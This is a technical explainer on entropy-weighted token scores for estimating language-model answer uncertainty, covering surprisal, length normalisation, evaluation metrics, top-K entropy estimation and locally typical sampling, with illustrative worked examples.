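# Entropy weighting of tokens in language-model uncertainty scores

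## What does an uncertainty score add up?

An uncertainty score is a number, computed from a language model's output, that should be high when the model's answer is likely to be wrong. Systems use such scores to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. One way to get a score with little extra computation is to combine the probabilities that the model already computes at each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Entropy weighting is a variant of this method that gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible continuations and less to tokens where it had only one. The aim is to discount words such as "of" and "the", which have little bearing on whether an answer is true.

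### Tokens, surprisal and entropy

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and the text so far. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) cites an OpenAI vocabulary of 199,997 tokens. A decoding rule then picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the distribution, often after a temperature setting has flattened or sharpened it.

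Herbold and Lemmerich use the question of Scotland's capital as one example. Suppose a small model, decoding greedily, answers "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." with the made-up probabilities below. For simplicity, each word is one token, and tokens missing from the table have zero probability.

| Token produced | Probability | Alternatives | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
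| The | 0.60 | It (0.25), Edinburgh (0.15) | 0.511 | 0.938 |
| capital | 0.95 | answer (0.05) | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| of | 0.99 | city (0.01) | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Scotland | 0.99 | the (0.01) | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| is | 0.98 | remains (0.02) | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Edinburgh | 0.55 | Glasgow (0.40), Aberdeen (0.05) | 0.598 | 0.845 |
| . | 0.95 | , (0.05) | 0.051 | 0.199 |

The last two columns hold the quantities on which everything else rests. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and $y_t$ for the token that the model actually produced there. The surprisal of that token is

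$$s_t = -\ln p_t(y_t).$$

It is zero for a token that was certain and grows as the token gets less likely. The natural logarithm gives the unit, the nat; a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. The token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v),$$

which is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could have come next, each counted by its probability. Entropy is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate the contrast with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the distribution may be nearly flat, and whatever word comes next is likely to be false.

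Entropy at a position is fixed before the model chooses a token, while surprisal depends on which token it chooses. If the model had sampled "Glasgow" instead of "Edinburgh", the surprisal at that position would have been 0.916 instead of 0.598, but the entropy would still have been 0.845. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the lowest surprisal. This minimum can't exceed the average surprisal, which is the entropy, so every surprisal in the table is below the entropy beside it.

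### The sum and the plain average

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

The surprisals for the Edinburgh answer add up to 1.252 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.286. This sum is already a sequence-level score, a single number for the uncertainty of the whole answer.

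Each further token multiplies the joint probability by a number no greater than one, so longer answers come out less probable even when nothing in them is doubtful. If the model added ten more tokens at a probability of 0.95 each, the sum would rise to 1.764 and the probability of the answer would fall to 0.171, though the doubt about the city would not change. For this reason, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) rejects the joint probability for comparing answers of different lengths.

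The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

This is a plain average, with equal weight for every token. For the Edinburgh answer it is 0.179 nats. Its exponential is the perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) uses length-normalised scores throughout. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses the mean log-probability for the same reason.

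However, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret dividing by length as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on the answer's length, and they note that it has little theoretical backing. In their experiments, which scored several sampled answers per question, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, a set of conversational questions whose reference answers vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where nearly all reference answers are a word or a short phrase. The survey *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (2023) adds that long texts can be harder to get right, and that dividing by length hides this difficulty.

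The plain average has not done well in later comparisons. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) pooled two models' outputs on question answering, translation and summarisation, and grouped them by length. It scored each method by the prediction rejection ratio, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average scored 0.71 on outputs of 7 to 24 characters, compared with 0.67 for the whole-answer probability. On outputs of 86 to 138 characters, the average scored 0.41 and the whole-answer probability 0.54. Both scored only 0.26 on the longest outputs.

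Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, concluded that length normalisation does harm in practically every setting they tried except the detection of scrambled inputs. On question answering, the summed surprisal of the greedy answer ranked among the three best methods in 37.5% of cases, while perplexity, its length-normalised counterpart, did so in 12.5%. One exception in their results was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Its normalised version reached the top three far more often than the unnormalised one. Even so, a new weighting that outperforms the plain average may not outperform the sum.

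Mean token entropy is the parallel score. It averages the other column of the table:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t,$$

which gives 0.341 nats for the Edinburgh answer. It describes the positions that the model passed through on the way to one particular answer. Herbold and Lemmerich stress that this is different from the entropy of all the answers the model could have given. Once the model has written "The", the positions that would have followed "It" drop out of the calculation.

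Averaged over enough sampled answers, surprisal and entropy estimate the same total uncertainty, but surprisal is often better for judging a single answer. Malinin and Gales combined ten translation models and ranked the resulting English-to-German sentences by uncertainty. The surprisal-based score reached a prediction rejection ratio of 45.8%, compared with 28.1% for the entropy-based score. The gap was narrower in speech recognition on clean recordings, at 65.9% to 61.2%. They explain that entropy relates to the chance of an error at a given position, whereas surprisal relates to the chance that the particular token chosen is an error. In translation, where many wordings are acceptable, the probabilities of the words not chosen add much irrelevant information. In Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, mean token entropy also scored below the plain average of surprisals in every length group.

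### Two complaints about equal weights

*Improving the Reliability of Large Language Models by Leveraging Uncertainty-Aware In-Context Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes two objections to averaging uncertainty over tokens. The first is that many tokens with little information dilute the few with high uncertainty. The second is that uncertainty about prepositions and other near-meaningless words may not matter at all. The objections seem similar but have different remedies.

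Dilution is arithmetic. Suppose one token has surprisal $u$ and the other $T-1$ tokens have a small surprisal $e$. The average is then

$$\bar{s} = e + \frac{u-e}{T},$$

so the mark that the doubtful token leaves on the score shrinks in proportion to length. A model that replied with the single word "Edinburgh" at a probability of 0.55 would score 0.598. The full sentence, with the same doubt about the city, scores 0.179, and the version with ten more predictable tokens scores 0.104. There may be a further push in this direction. *REFA* (2024), a paper on training models from preference data, conjectures that longer responses have lower average surprisal because later tokens get easier to predict once a text has taken a direction. It allows for exceptions such as incoherent text and unfamiliar subject matter.

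The most extreme way to avoid dilution is to keep only the least probable token. Manakul and colleagues tried this on 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, judging each score by the area under its precision-recall curve. The maximum surprisal scored 87.5 in finding sentences with any inaccuracy, compared with 83.2 for the average and 73.0 for guessing. The average did better in finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, scoring 38.9 to the maximum's 35.9. Yang and colleagues found that the plain sum worked best on science questions. With the Llama model, it ranked right and wrong answers correctly 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the least probable token and 67.9% for the length-normalised score. They had already limited the effect of length by scoring only the sentence that contained the decision, usually the first.

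Summing token scores, like averaging them, includes uncertainty about wording that doesn't affect the answer's meaning. In the Edinburgh answer, the word "The" supplies about two-fifths of both the total surprisal and the total entropy. All of that comes from the choice between opening with "The", "It" or the name of the city, and none of those openings makes the answer any less true. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, a model may be unsure whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" without being unsure which city is the capital.

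Entropy weighting reduces dilution. Any weight that rises with entropy counts "Edinburgh" for more than "of" or "is", so padding the answer with predictable tokens lowers the score less. Entropy weighting reduces the influence of irrelevant tokens only if they have low entropy. The most likely irrelevant tokens are function words, such as articles, prepositions and auxiliaries. In the example, "of" and "is" do have low entropy, but "The" has the highest entropy in the sentence, higher even than the city's name, so entropy weighting would give it the largest weight. The example's numbers are made up, but the first word of a sentence often has high entropy because a sentence can usually begin in several ways.

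### Ranking wrong answers and stating a confidence

To test a score, researchers have a model answer many questions, grade the answers, and check whether the wrong ones tend to have higher uncertainty. The most common measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (Kuhn and colleagues' definition has the two answers the other way round, apparently by a slip, since they too treat higher values as better.)

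AUROC needs a verdict of right or wrong on every answer, and the verdict is often shaky. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a threshold of 0.3. Vashurin and colleagues object that the choice of such thresholds has been arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Ielanskyi and colleagues worked out what bad grading does. If a grader flips a fraction $q$ of the verdicts at random, an AUROC of $A$ becomes

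$$A(1-2q) + q,$$

so with one verdict in ten flipped, 0.80 drops to 0.74. Random errors of this kind shrink every method's result alike and leave the order intact, given enough data. Systematic errors can favour one method over another. When they picked the most flattering grader for each method in turn, perplexity's share of top-three places on question answering rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. That is a large swing from a choice many readers would skip over, and a small reported gain in AUROC deserves suspicion for the same reason.

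The prediction rejection ratio asks how well a score chooses which answers to withhold. One discards the most uncertain answers step by step and plots the average quality of those that remain. A useful score makes quality climb quickly. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) explains, the ratio compares the area gained over random rejection with the area that an oracle would gain by discarding the answers in exact order of quality:

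$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

An uncertainty score that performs worse than random gets a negative value. The measure allows for degrees of quality, so it suits translation and summarisation, where few outputs are simply right or wrong.

Both measures look only at order. Doubling every score, or taking its exponential, changes neither. Expected calibration error, or ECE, tests something else: whether a stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by the number $n_b$ of answers in it:

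$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

A model that is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help find the errors. A score can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be useless as a percentage. The Edinburgh answer shows how easily a score can fail as a percentage. Converting the sum back into a probability gives a confidence of 0.286, and converting the plain average gives 0.836, while the model's probability for the city itself was 0.55.

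Kuhn and colleagues prefer AUROC for free text because calibration measures would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which nobody can compute. Vashurin and colleagues avoid this problem by using graded answers to fit a curve from uncertainty to average quality that can only move in one direction, a method called isotonic regression. The output can be read as an expected quality between 0 and 1. This rescaling can fix poor calibration but not a poor ranking, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Changing the token weights does alter the ranking, so AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio are the fairer tests of whether entropy weighting finds more wrong answers.

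## How does entropy weighting change the score?

A plain average gives every token the same share, $1/T$. A weighted average gives token $t$ a share $w_t$ instead, with all the shares adding up to 1. *Semantic Energy* (2025), a paper on detecting false answers, writes the general form for entropies as $\sum_t w_t H_t$ and notes that some earlier work uses such weights to favour the tokens that matter most to a response. Entropy weighting takes the weights from entropy alone. Its smoothest version makes each weight proportional to the token's entropy:

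$$w_t = \frac{H_t}{\sum_j H_j}.$$

These weights can multiply either surprisal or entropy itself, which gives two scores:

$$S_s = \frac{\sum_t H_t\,s_t}{\sum_t H_t}, \qquad S_H = \frac{\sum_t H_t^2}{\sum_t H_t}.$$

Equal weighting would give each of the seven tokens in the Edinburgh answer a weight of 0.14. Entropy weighting gives "of" 0.02 and "Edinburgh" 0.35. It raises the average surprisal from 0.179 to 0.422 and the average entropy from 0.341 to 0.706. However, "The" gets the largest weight, 0.39.

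This formula seems to have no founding paper, and published sequence-level scores with exactly these weights are hard to find. Explicit entropy weights do appear in work on training, where *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) describes a class of fine-tuning methods that give tokens with higher entropy more weight, so that a model learns more from the positions where it had several plausible continuations. These methods are not meant to tell right answers from wrong ones. Published uncertainty scores usually take a cruder approach and keep only the most uncertain token or the few most uncertain tokens.

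### Why spikes count for so much

The self-weighted score $S_H$ has a simple relation to the plain average. The variance of the entropies is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, so the mean of their squares is $\bar{H}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(H)$. Dividing the top and bottom of $S_H$ by $T$ then gives

$$S_H = \frac{\bar{H}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(H)}{\bar{H}} = \bar{H} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\bar{H}}.$$

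The entropy-weighted score is the contraharmonic mean of the token entropies. If every token has the same entropy, the weighting doesn't change the score. Otherwise, the score lies between the average and maximum token entropy, and it is higher when entropy is spread more unevenly across the answer.

Take a new set of made-up entropies for "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", without the full stop:

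| The | capital | of | Scotland | is | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.60 |

An entropy of 1.60 nats is about that of an even choice among five cities. The entropies add up to 2.00, so the plain average is 0.33. Their squares add up to 2.595, so the self-weighted score is 2.595 / 2.00, or 1.30. The city's name has 80% of the weight. The identity gives the same result. The variance is 0.321, and dividing it by the mean gives 0.96. Adding the mean of 0.33 gives 1.30 after rounding. An answer with an entropy of 0.33 at all six positions would have the same plain average but a self-weighted score of 0.33.

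Rewarding unevenness has an odd side effect. Suppose the entropy at "is" rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and nothing else changes. The model is now less certain at one position and no more certain anywhere, yet the self-weighted score drops from 1.30 to 1.18. The new, moderate entropy takes weight away from the spike. Calculus gives the general rule:

$$\frac{\partial S_H}{\partial H_t} = \frac{2H_t - S_H}{\sum_j H_j},$$

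so a small increase in a token's entropy lowers the score whenever that entropy is below half the current score. Here that applies to every token except the city's name.

Making $w_t$ proportional to $H_t^{\alpha}$ lets the power $\alpha$ control how strongly the weights favor high-entropy tokens. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain average, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the self-weighted score. With $\alpha = 2$ the example scores 1.58, and as $\alpha$ grows the score approaches the maximum, 1.60.

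The scale used to measure entropy can also give spikes extra weight. Manakul and colleagues define entropy in the usual way in their main text, but their appendix says they implement it as $2^{H}$, with $H$ in bits. This is roughly the number of equally likely options that would produce the same entropy. Taking the exponential doesn't change which token is most uncertain or how answers rank by their maximum, but it does affect an average. In the six-token example, the average number of options is 1.73, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.55 nats, compared with 0.33 for the plain average. Averaging exponentials is therefore a mild form of entropy weighting, even though the formula has no explicit weights.

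### Thresholds, top tokens and the maximum

Instead of shrinking the weights of low-entropy tokens, one can set them to zero. A threshold $\tau$ keeps the set $A$ of tokens with entropy of at least $\tau$ and averages over those:

$$S_\tau = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} H_t, \qquad A = \{t : H_t \ge \tau\}.$$

This needs a convention for answers in which no token passes, such as a score of zero. A top-$m$ rule avoids the problem by keeping a set $W_m$ of the $m$ highest-entropy tokens, wherever they lie:

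$$S_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in W_m} H_t.$$

The score is the maximum, $\max_t H_t$, when $m = 1$ and the plain average when $m = T$. Surprisal can replace entropy inside any of these sums, while entropy still determines which tokens count.

The rules respond differently to changes in an answer. The table gives each rule's score for the six-token example, for the same answer with ten more tokens at an entropy of 0.05, and for the original answer with the entropy at "is" raised to 0.50.

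| Rule | Original | Ten predictable tokens added | "is" raised to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Self-weighted | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Threshold, $\tau = 0.4$ | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Top 2 tokens | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Top 10%, rounded up | 1.60 | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Maximum | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Padding halves the plain average but lowers the self-weighted score by only about a fifth. It leaves the threshold, top-2 and maximum scores unchanged, but it affects a score that averages a fixed percentage of tokens, because a longer answer brings more tokens into the selection, including some that are nearly certain. Raising a token's entropy can lower both the self-weighted score and the threshold score. The effect is sharper with the threshold, where a token that has just become uncertain enough to pass can pull the average down. A top-$m$ average and a maximum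 never fall when a token's entropy rises.

Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, use a top-$m$ rule for the usual reason that stop words and formatting tokens can dilute the positions that matter. They rank tokens by entropy multiplied by a measure of how little evidence supports the candidates, which they compute from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding a constant to every logit changes this measure but leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged. With two candidates, logits of 10 and 10 give the same even split as logits of 1 and 1, but the lower pair gets nearly five times the uncertainty. Their formula puts a minus sign before the product, so taking its "top" values literally would select the least uncertain tokens, but the surrounding text makes clear that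 they mean the most uncertain. They then scale the result up when the model's internal states are more scattered.

Some methods instead select tokens by the probability the model gave them. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses the least probable 10% of tokens in a model's written reasoning, because going beyond about 15% adds likelier tokens that dilute the signal. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) uses the $K$ lowest token probabilities in a proposed change to a program. That paper also notes that these tokens should not all be treated as equally informative, because a correct token can come from a spread-out distribution.

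Existing software already uses the maximum token entropy. CVS Health's *Minimum Token Negentropy*, a documentation page for the company's uncertainty library, describes a confidence score that rescales each token's entropy so that 1 means certainty and 0 means an even split, then reports the lowest value in the response. That value comes from the token with the highest entropy, and the page calls the score a "weakest link" detector. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which is about predicting whether generated code works, uses both the minimum and the average of the same rescaled entropy.

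It's also possible to combine the average and the maximum without choosing weights for individual tokens. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, collect the token entropies from answers that a judge has accepted as correct. Let $\hat{F}_0(z)$ be the fraction of those entropies that are at most $z$. Their Calibrated Entropy Score is

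$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{H}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(H_{\max})}.$$

If the six-token answer's average exceeded 75% of the reference entropies and its maximum exceeded 98%, the score would be about 0.86. Because the score uses these fractions instead of raw entropies, a spike has a limited effect. Once the maximum exceeds nearly all the reference entropies, raising it further hardly changes the score, whereas a raw maximum would keep growing.

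### Surprisal under greedy decoding and sampling

When the weights multiply surprisal, the result depends on how the two quantities vary together. The same algebra as before gives

$$S_s = \bar{s} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H, s)}{\bar{H}},$$

where the covariance is positive if tokens with above-average entropy tend to have above-average surprisal. Entropy weighting then raises the score above the plain average.

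Greedy decoding makes a positive covariance between entropy and surprisal likely, because it keeps each token's surprisal at or below the entropy at its position. A token with high surprisal must therefore have high entropy. Because the weights tend to rise with the surprisals they multiply, weighted surprisal behaves much like self-weighted entropy and also gives higher scores to answers with spikes. But entropy and surprisal do not always rise together. In the seven-token Edinburgh answer, "The" has more entropy than the city's name but less surprisal, because its most probable option has a higher probability.

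Sampling removes the upper limit on surprisal. If the model draws "Glasgow" in that answer and the entropies elsewhere stay the same, the weighted surprisal rises from 0.422 to 0.534, while the self-weighted entropy stays at 0.706. A score built only from entropies can reflect the model's lack of a firm answer, but not which of the two cities it named.

Weighted surprisal can miss an error when an unlikely token appears at a nearly certain position. Suppose sampling produces a token with a probability of 0.01 at a position whose entropy is only 0.056, as for "of" in the original table. Its surprisal is 4.605 nats, which adds 0.66 to a plain average over seven tokens but only 0.11 to the entropy-weighted average. That reduction may be right if the token was a harmless change of wording. But if the token turned a correct statement into a false one, entropy weighting downweights the best available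 evidence of the error.

### Moving the spike to another word

In the six-token example, the high entropy fell on the city's name, where a reader would want it. If "of" and "Edinburgh" swapped entropies, "of" would have 1.60 and "Edinburgh" 0.05. This could happen if several continuations were plausible after "The capital" but the city was never in doubt. The plain average would still be 0.33 and the self-weighted score would still be 1.30. Every other rule in the comparison table would also give the same result as before, because these scores depend only on the set of entropies in the answer, not on which token has which.

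Weighted surprisal does not depend on token position either. It stays the same if the surprisals at the two positions are swapped along with the entropies. Villani and colleagues' score is also independent of position. They build this into their theory by assuming that, for a given length, the entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from a single distribution, which they acknowledge holds only approximately.

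*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) criticizes the plain average because hesitation between acceptable phrasings raises it just as much as hesitation over the answer. Entropy weighting doesn't remove this problem and can make it worse. When the entropy spike is on "of", a harmless choice of wording gets 80% of the weight, compared with 17% under equal weights. The case for entropy weighting therefore depends on the empirical claim that high entropy usually falls on words that matter, which the formula doesn't ensure.

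Position starts to matter if the score counts only certain tokens. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026), which trains models on mathematical reasoning, takes the maximum entropy only over the numbers that the model computes. If the score in the example counted only the city's name, it would be 1.60 with the spike on "Edinburgh" and 0.05 with the spike on "of". But the extra information comes from knowing each token's role, which can't be determined from entropy.

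### Correcting a token only where entropy is high

Entropy can also act as a switch. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, wanted to stop summarisation models from inventing details. They suspected that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in general, whether or not the source document supports them. A standard remedy is to score a candidate by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more probable the candidate becomes when the model can see the document. The rule in their paper applies this correction only at high-entropy positions. For a candidate $y$, a document $x$ and the summary so far $y_{<t}$, the score is

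$$\ln p(y \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[H_t \ge \tau]\,\ln p(y \mid y_{<t}).$$

The last probability comes from a separate language model that is not given the document. The bracket equals 1 when the entropy reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

One of their examples concerns a news report about a drunk driver who killed a police community support officer. Ordinary decoding began the summary with "A man has been jailed", while the entropy-gated rule began with "A drink-driver". Some made-up probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.08 with the document and 0.04 without it, while "drink-driver" has 0.07 with the document and 0.0005 without it. "Man" is more probable with the document, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the switch on, it scores −0.92 and "drink-driver" scores 1.14.

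The gate limited the loss in ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, to 0.977%, compared with 3.13% when mutual information was used at every position instead of only where entropy was high. The evidence on accuracy was less clear, because one automatic measure of factual support improved for both tested models and another got worse for both. The researchers put more trust in the measure that improved because its classifier had been trained on the same kind of summaries. For the driving case, the weaker model wrote under the new rule that the crash "killed a couple", although the report describes one victim.

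This rule was a way of choosing tokens, not of scoring a finished answer. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software library of uncertainty methods, turned it into a score by averaging over the tokens of an answer and reversing the sign. Writing $s^{0}_t$ for a token's surprisal without the document or prompt, the score is

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(s_t - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[H_t \ge \tau]\,s^{0}_t\Bigr).$$

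The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists van der Poel and colleagues' score among token-based uncertainty scores. In their formula, every token keeps its surprisal at full weight, and only the correction depends on the entropy threshold. Vashurin and colleagues instead summarise the score as considering only the tokens above the threshold, which makes it sound like the threshold rule described earlier.

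The correction also works in the opposite direction from entropy weighting, which gives high-entropy positions extra influence. Surprisal is never negative, so subtracting $s^{0}_t$ can only lower the uncertainty at those positions. The reduction is largest for tokens that would have been very unlikely without the prompt. With the made-up numbers above, "drink-driver" would contribute −1.14 to the sum, making the whole summary look more certain.

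### Estimating entropy from the top few tokens

All of these formulas assume access to the whole next-token distribution, but commercial interfaces often return log-probabilities for only the few most probable tokens. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's limit as 20 at the time of writing. Manakul and colleagues had only five for GPT-3 and thought this was probably too few.

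There are three common ways to estimate entropy from the top $K$ probabilities. Moslonka and colleagues sum $-p \ln p$ over the visible tokens and ignore the rest. *EAGer* (2025), which uses entropy to decide where a model should explore alternative continuations, rescales the visible probabilities to add up to 1 before computing the entropy, as do Medina and colleagues. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) adds an "other" token that holds the remaining probability. None of these estimates can exceed the true entropy, and the rescaled estimate also cannot exceed $\ln K$, which is 1.61 nats for five tokens and 3.00 for twenty.

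For most tokens, the loss is tiny. If the leftover probability is $Q$ and $M$ tokens share it, the terms missing from the simple sum come to at most

$$Q \ln\frac{M}{Q},$$

which is the value when the $M$ tokens share it equally. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from a Mistral model and found that the median leftover probability was below 0.0001 by $K = 10$. They let the model sample only from its 50 most probable tokens, so $M$ is 40, and the missing entropy is at most about 0.001 nats. They also report that their detector gained little from going beyond eight to ten tokens.

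High-entropy tokens influence an entropy-weighted score more than the median token does. If 30% of the probability at one of these positions lay outside the top 20 tokens, the same formula with $M = 30$ would give an upper bound of 1.38 nats on the missing entropy. The error may therefore be largest at the positions that the weighting is meant to emphasise.

It can even reverse their order. Suppose that at position A, five tokens have a probability of 0.10 each and fifty more have 0.01 each. At position B, five tokens have 0.20 each and no other token is possible.

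| Estimate (nats) | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 3.45 | 1.61 |
| Top 5, simple sum | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Top 5, rescaled | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Top 5, with "other" | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| Top 20, simple sum | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Top 20, rescaled | 2.40 | 1.61 |
| Top 20, with "other" | 2.21 | 1.61 |

Position A has more than twice the entropy of position B. With five tokens, two of the three estimates rank A below B, and the rescaled estimate makes them equal. A rule that kept only the most uncertain token could therefore pick B instead of A. With twenty tokens, all three estimates rank A above B but still understate the difference. Truncation can also make greedy surprisal exceed the estimated entropy, though it never exceeds the true entropy. The surprisal of a top token at position A is 2.30 nats, more than any of the five-token estimates.

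The number of tokens, $K$, also affects any score that divides by $\ln K$, as CVS Health's does. Position B gets a confidence of 0 when $K = 5$, because an even split among five tokens is the most uncertain distribution possible. With $K = 15$, the setting in the documentation's example, the same distribution gets 0.41. A cut-off for rejecting answers therefore doesn't carry over from one value of $K$ to another.

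If an interface returns only one candidate per position, rescaling gives that token a probability of 1. The estimated entropy is then zero everywhere, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes for a score of its own that averages rescaled entropies. The weights $H_t / \sum_j H_j$ become zero divided by zero. The "other" token still allows a rough estimate that can distinguish a top probability of 0.99 from one of 0.55. The simple sum is less reliable because $-p \ln p$ falls as the probability drops below about 0.37. A top token with a probability of 0.05 would therefore look less uncertain than one with 0.37.

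## Does local typicality justify the weighting?

Entropy is the expected surprisal at a position, so a token at a low-entropy position can be expected to carry little information. If text is locally typical, meaning that each token's surprisal is close to the entropy at its position, this would hold for each token and not only on average, which seems to strengthen the case for discounting such tokens. But local typicality comes from research on making generated text sound natural, and it concerns the gap between surprisal and entropy, whereas entropy weighting depends on the size of the entropy.

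### The locally typical set

In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues tried to explain why language models often write badly when a decoder looks for the most probable text. In one set of translation experiments they cite, the most probable output was usually an empty string. Their explanation starts from uniform information density, the psycholinguistic hypothesis that speakers spread information fairly evenly over an utterance. A word with very high surprisal risks a misunderstanding, and one with very low surprisal is inefficient. They also cite cross-language comparisons that found a trade-off between information content and speech rate.

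They turn this into a condition on every token. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, a text of $T$ tokens belongs to the locally typical set if

$$|s_t - H_t| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Their hypothesis is that human text tends to meet this condition for some $\varepsilon$. They tested this by computing $s_t - H_t$ on human-written text for three generation tasks, and found distributions with a peak near zero. The location of the peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a model's probabilities matched human usage exactly, surprisal would equal entropy on average, whatever habits people had. The hypothesis requires the surprisal of individual tokens to stay close to the entropy, but it doesn't specify a value of $\varepsilon$.

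The name comes from an older concept, the typical set of information theory, which constrains only the average:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t - h\right| < \varepsilon.$$

Here $h$ is the entropy rate, the entropy per symbol in the long run. Meister and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it isn't typical at a tolerance of 0.1, because its average surprisal is 0.511 nats per toss and the entropy is 0.673. Sequences with about 60 heads are typical, and as sequences get longer, the typical ones together have nearly all the probability.

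The local condition gives different results for the same coin. The surprisal of each head differs from the entropy by 0.162 nats, and that of each tail by 0.243. At a tolerance of 0.1, no sequence is locally typical. At 0.2, only sequences of all heads are, and at 0.25 every sequence is. This agrees with a proof by Meister and colleagues that, for independent symbols drawn from one distribution, every locally typical sequence is also typical at the same tolerance, since if each deviation is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so is their average. Meister and colleagues write that there is "no strong theoretical relationship" between the two sets outside that special case. The entropies along one text need not average to the long-run rate.

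Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, get a more general result by comparing average surprisal with the average token entropy along the text itself. They prove that the two converge in long texts sampled from a language model, assuming only that every possible token has a probability above some tiny floor, such as $10^{-10}$. Any locally typical text also has an average surprisal close to its average entropy, because small deviations have a small average. The reverse doesn't hold, since one very surprising token can offset many predictable ones.

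Locally typical sampling applies the token-by-token idea during generation. At each position, the algorithm keeps the tokens with the smallest $|s - H|$ until their total probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, then samples from those. With $\tau = 0.2$, human raters gave its stories 4.15 out of 5. Stories by people scored 4.12, and those from the better setting of nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a threshold, scored 4.13. The standard errors were 0.02, so these differences are negligible. In summarisation, locally typical sampling scored 4.32 at best, and beam search, which looks for high-probability text, scored 4.35. A clearer benefit was that most values of $\tau$ kept repetition in stories near the human level.

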